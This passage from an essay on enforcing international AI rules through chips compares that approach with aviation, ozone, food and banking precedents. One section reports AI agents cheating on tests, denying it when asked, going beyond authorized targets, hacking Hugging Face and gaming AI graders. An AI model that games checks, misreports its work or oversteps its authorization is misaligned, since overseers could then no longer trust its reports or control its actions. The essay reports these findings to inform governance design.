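A government that expects to escape part of a rule has less reason to fight over its text. Suppose a rule would cost a country $10 billion if applied in full, but the government expects to avoid 80 percent of the cost through delays and exemptions. Changing the draft is worth at most $2 billion to that government. If AI systems enforce the rule in full, changing the draft is worth up to $10 billion.

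Countries began to block unwelcome limits at Codex once those limits counted in trade disputes. They would probably try harder to block self-enforcing AI rules, because a country can defend a stricter food rule at the WTO or accept retaliation, but would have neither option if a chip enforced the rule.

Governments would also want their exemptions in the text. This could slow negotiations and weaken the rule. But other states could see an exemption in the code, whereas they may never learn that a transport ministry has stopped checking something.

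Some rules can't be written precisely enough for automatic enforcement. Aarne and Petrie point out that a computation is often dangerous only because of how somebody later uses the result, which a chip cannot observe. They suggest that chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training, while developers of other powerful models share test results that governments can verify. Officials would still judge many of the difficult cases.

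### One mistake in every country

National regulators make different mistakes when they turn an international standard into law, but if they all run the same software, they share its mistakes. For example, the reversal fault that appeared in the mid-air collision at Überlingen was in every aircraft with that version of the collision-avoidance software.

Suppose 50 countries each write their own version of a rule, and each has a 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake. On average 2.5 countries will make one, and it is almost impossible that all 50 will. If they share one text with the same 5 percent chance of a mistake, the average is still 2.5, but either every country has the mistake or none does. A mistake that shut down harmless hospital software would be much worse under a shared text, because no neighbouring country could help.

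When a mistake makes a rule too lax, a shared rule may be safer than separate national ones if a single dangerous model could harm the whole world, despite the risk of a shared mistake. If each text has a 5 percent chance of leaving a serious gap, the chance that at least one of 50 countries has such a gap is 92 percent with separate versions (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), compared with 5 percent with one common text. This calculation assumes that national mistakes are independent and that the common text is no worse than the national ones. Experts could probably make the common text better by spending more time testing it.

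### Who controls the updates

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, holds digital keys. All approvers must sign a new set of rules before the chips will accept it. Each version expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chips then lock unless they have received a new version or an extension. A majority of approvers can extend the current version.

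With five approvers, any one could block a new rule. Any three could keep the old rules in force by extending them, and any three could also shut down every chip in the system by refusing both a new version and an extension. No majority at the existing bodies has comparable power. If most of ICAO's Council refused to vote on anything, aircraft would keep flying under the current standards.

The number of signatures needed for an extension therefore matters as much as the number needed for a new rule. If one signature were enough, no group could threaten a shutdown, but a single state could prolong rules that the others urgently wanted to replace. Requiring more signatures would make that harder, but would give states that withhold theirs more bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie note that some might welcome this power because it would let countries that are behind in AI demand safer development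 or a share of the benefits.

Unanimity also tends to produce lenient rules. If the five approvers disagree about how dangerous a technology is, they can tighten the limit only as far as the least worried of them will accept. Majority voting would avoid this, but the other states could then agree on a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in one country. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. Smaller states might share a single key, which would protect them as a group, much as the Montreal Protocol's double majority does for groups of countries.

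The engineers who prepare the updates would also have power, because few ministers would understand the code they were signing, just as few delegates could read the tables behind the newest collision-avoidance software. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs design the hardware together and justify each choice to each other. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would run only if both processors agreed. Either arrangement would let a government rely on engineers it trusts, but joint work on every update would take time.

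### How long it would take to change a threshold

Suppose an AI rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent on a test. Experts then find that models scoring 20 percent are already dangerous, so states want to lower the threshold. The next table estimates how long the existing procedures would take to make that change, based on their deadlines and past cases.

| Procedure | Usual time | Fastest plausible time |
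|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard | About 32 months | About 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 12 to 24 months | Just over 6 months |
| Codex standard | 2 to 3 years, plus national law | 1 to 2 years, plus national law |
| Basel standard | 3 to 8 years | No fixed minimum |

ICAO can shorten its usual process for urgent proposals. The distress-tracking standard took 14 months from preliminary review to adoption, according to dates in *ICAO GADSS Update Aircraft Tracking* (2017). The six-month estimate assumes that the Council skips consultation, that drafting and voting take two months, and that the standard applies as soon as it becomes effective, four months later.

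A Montreal Protocol adjustment normally takes at least a year because of its two six-month waiting periods. If a proposal just misses the deadline for one annual meeting, it waits another year. An extraordinary meeting could avoid that wait, and the parties could shorten the second waiting period by choosing an earlier starting date, but the first would still apply.

The Codex Commission also meets about once a year, and a new limit takes three sessions, or two if nobody objects. A disputed limit can take far longer, as the one for ractopamine did. The Basel range runs from the planned start of the crypto-asset standard to the point when most members had the last part of Basel III in force. Basel members could in principle agree within weeks, but each regulator would still have to change its own rules.

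AI systems can improve much faster than this. On 25 March 2026, the ARC Prize foundation announced ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every puzzle environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. The following scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | Score | Days since launch |
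|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | 106 |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 121 |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 99.95% | 161 |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 100% | 237 |

If the AI rule had used this test, and states had begun to lower the threshold on launch day, they would have had four months before a model on this list passed 20 percent. None of the fixed procedures would have finished in that time, even in an emergency. By November the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all scored above 97 percent. The test could hardly distinguish between them, so states would have needed a new test as well as a new threshold.

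Part of the rise came from how ARC Prize ran the test. The two highest scores came from a setup that was adapted to OpenAI's models and preserved their earlier reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent on that setup in November. If the threshold had been 65 percent, GPT-6 Astra would have been below it on the standard setup and far above it on the adapted one. A rule would have to specify the setup, and developers would have a strong interest in which one the experts chose.

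Puzzle scores do not measure danger, and ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case. States could choose a threshold with a large safety margin, but a margin that looked large in March could be gone before a two-year procedure finished.

Self-enforcement would speed up the last stage, when an approved change is put into effect. Chips could receive an approved update within days, while airlines had more than six years to install the corrected collision-avoidance software. Self-enforcement would not shorten the negotiations, and might lengthen them because governments would have more at stake in the text.

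### Systems that work around the wording

Banks also looked for ways to satisfy capital rules without reducing their risks. With AI, the regulated system itself may search for such loopholes. A developer might train a model to complete as many tasks as possible within the rules, and the model could find an action that the people who wrote the rule would have forbidden if they had thought of it. An official who considers the rule's purpose can object to that action, but a machine that checks only the wording will allow it.

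Recent tests show that AI agents sometimes cheat, meaning they get credit for a task without doing it properly. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models in 25 scenarios, cheating rates ranged from under 1 percent to more than 60 percent, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated least (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026). In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five advanced models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

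Developers have made progress in keeping AI systems within authorized limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test of whether models go beyond an authorized target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test itself, after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. An AI system that decides whether another one has obeyed a rule is in much the same position as that grader.

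Cheating on an ordinary task is very different from evading an international rule, so these rates do not predict how often models would evade one. But low rates can still matter at scale, since at 0.8 percent an agent would cheat in about 80 of 10,000 runs. A rule meant to prevent a single catastrophe needs further protection, such as a second system that checks different evidence and people who investigate results that seem too good.

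### The case for automatic enforcement

Slack has drawbacks that its defenders can easily overlook. States adopt rules and then fail to apply them, as ICAO's average audit score of 69 percent suggests. The United States obtained a large exemption for methyl bromide partly because it could bargain longer than others. A chip that applied one limit everywhere would give powerful countries fewer chances to bargain for exemptions once the rule was in force. It might also require fewer intrusive inspections.

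Equal application could reassure rivals too. A government might accept a limit if it knew that its rival's chips had the same one, even if the rival's promise might not be enough. Aarne and Petrie add that a state could not suddenly abandon such an agreement, because it could not rewrite the rules in its chips by itself. Countries falling behind in AI would have a more lasting guarantee of some say over the technology, and so less reason to use military force while they still had an advantage.

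Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to examine when two rival powers would keep an agreement. Cooperation has a value of 1. If one side defects, both race to develop AI. Defection does not pay as long as

V × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1

*V* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both states, and *w* is the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If *V* is 1.5 and *p* is 10 percent, a state should defect only if *w* is at least 74 percent. If *V* is 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent, so a fairly small head start could be enough to justify defecting.

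The result depends heavily on values that nobody can measure, but the model is useful for comparing the two kinds of agreement. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips, because each side could respond immediately if the other stopped complying. With chip enforcement, a state that evaded the rules could build up a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. This weakens the argument that automatic enforcement would reassure rivals, though they think it might work better than verification if a few hours of violation could give one side a decisive advantage.

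Automatic enforcement seems most promising for narrow limits on things a chip can measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run. It is much less attractive for rules about dangerous abilities or intentions, where experts still disagree about what to measure.

### Remedies and their precedents

Aarne and Petrie recommend that rules carry expiry dates, so that everyone has to install the latest ones. The Montreal Protocol's first methyl bromide exemptions, which lasted only one year, are a partial precedent, but those were permissions, and the ban remained when they expired. If an AI rule expires, states must decide what replaces it. Shutting the chips down completely would give too much power to whoever refused to sign. It would be better for the chips to return to a basic set of rules that allowed small computations and previously approved uses but blocked new large training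 runs. Aarne and Petrie consider this desirable but technically hard for early versions.

Introducing rules in stages has clearer precedents. The EU required corrected collision-avoidance software in new aircraft before existing ones, and some countries are phasing in Basel's output floor. They did this mainly to spread the cost, but it could also help catch mistakes. If a million chips were under the system, an update could go to 10,000 in the first week, 100,000 in the second and the rest in the third. A fault that showed up in the first week would affect 1 percent of the chips. But the other 99 percent would still follow the old rule, which could be dangerous if the update closed a serious gap. States might use stages for routine changes and allow faster updates when several of them agree that the danger is urgent.

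Requiring approval from several states has ample precedent, since ICAO, the Basel Committee and the Montreal Protocol all require it in some form. But none of them gives states keys that the equipment needs to keep working, so the rules on vetoes and extensions would need more care than the voting rules of an ordinary treaty body.

There is also precedent for letting people suspend a rule, since pilots may refuse a dangerous instruction from collision-avoidance software. For AI, the right design depends on which mistake the person is correcting. Letting a hospital system run after a faulty update carries little risk, so one country's regulator could have the power to allow it for a few days and report each use. Lifting the limit on a very large training run could cause the disaster that the rule was meant to prevent, so it should require the agreement of several states. If suspensions were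 easy in both cases, governments would soon regain all the leeway they had before.

Aarne and Petrie describe a related safeguard for licences that chips need to keep working. Any one of several major states could sign a licence, so chips would stop only if all of them refused. This would make it hard for one government to switch off a rival's computers, but equally hard to stop a developer protected by just one of those states.

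The best-established remedy is to fix a rule's aim in the treaty or law and make its numbers easier to change. Montreal Protocol adjustments, the IAEA's significant quantities and the AI Act's computing threshold all work this way. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose an expert panel that would revise such thresholds regularly and could lower them whenever developers reached a known level of performance with less computation. If a result that used to take 10²⁵ calculations took only 4 × 10²⁴, the panel would cut the threshold by the same 60 percent.

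States could agree in advance on limits to what the panel may change, for example by letting it reduce the threshold to a tenth of its original value without a vote. If the panel reviewed the evidence in two weeks and the chips received the change in stages over another three, the process would take about five weeks, which would have been fast enough for the first four months of ARC-AGI-3. It would not have helped once the leading models had nearly perfect scores, because the panel would then have needed authority to replace the test. States would probably hesitate to grant that authority, since a new test can change which models the rule covers as much as an amendment would.
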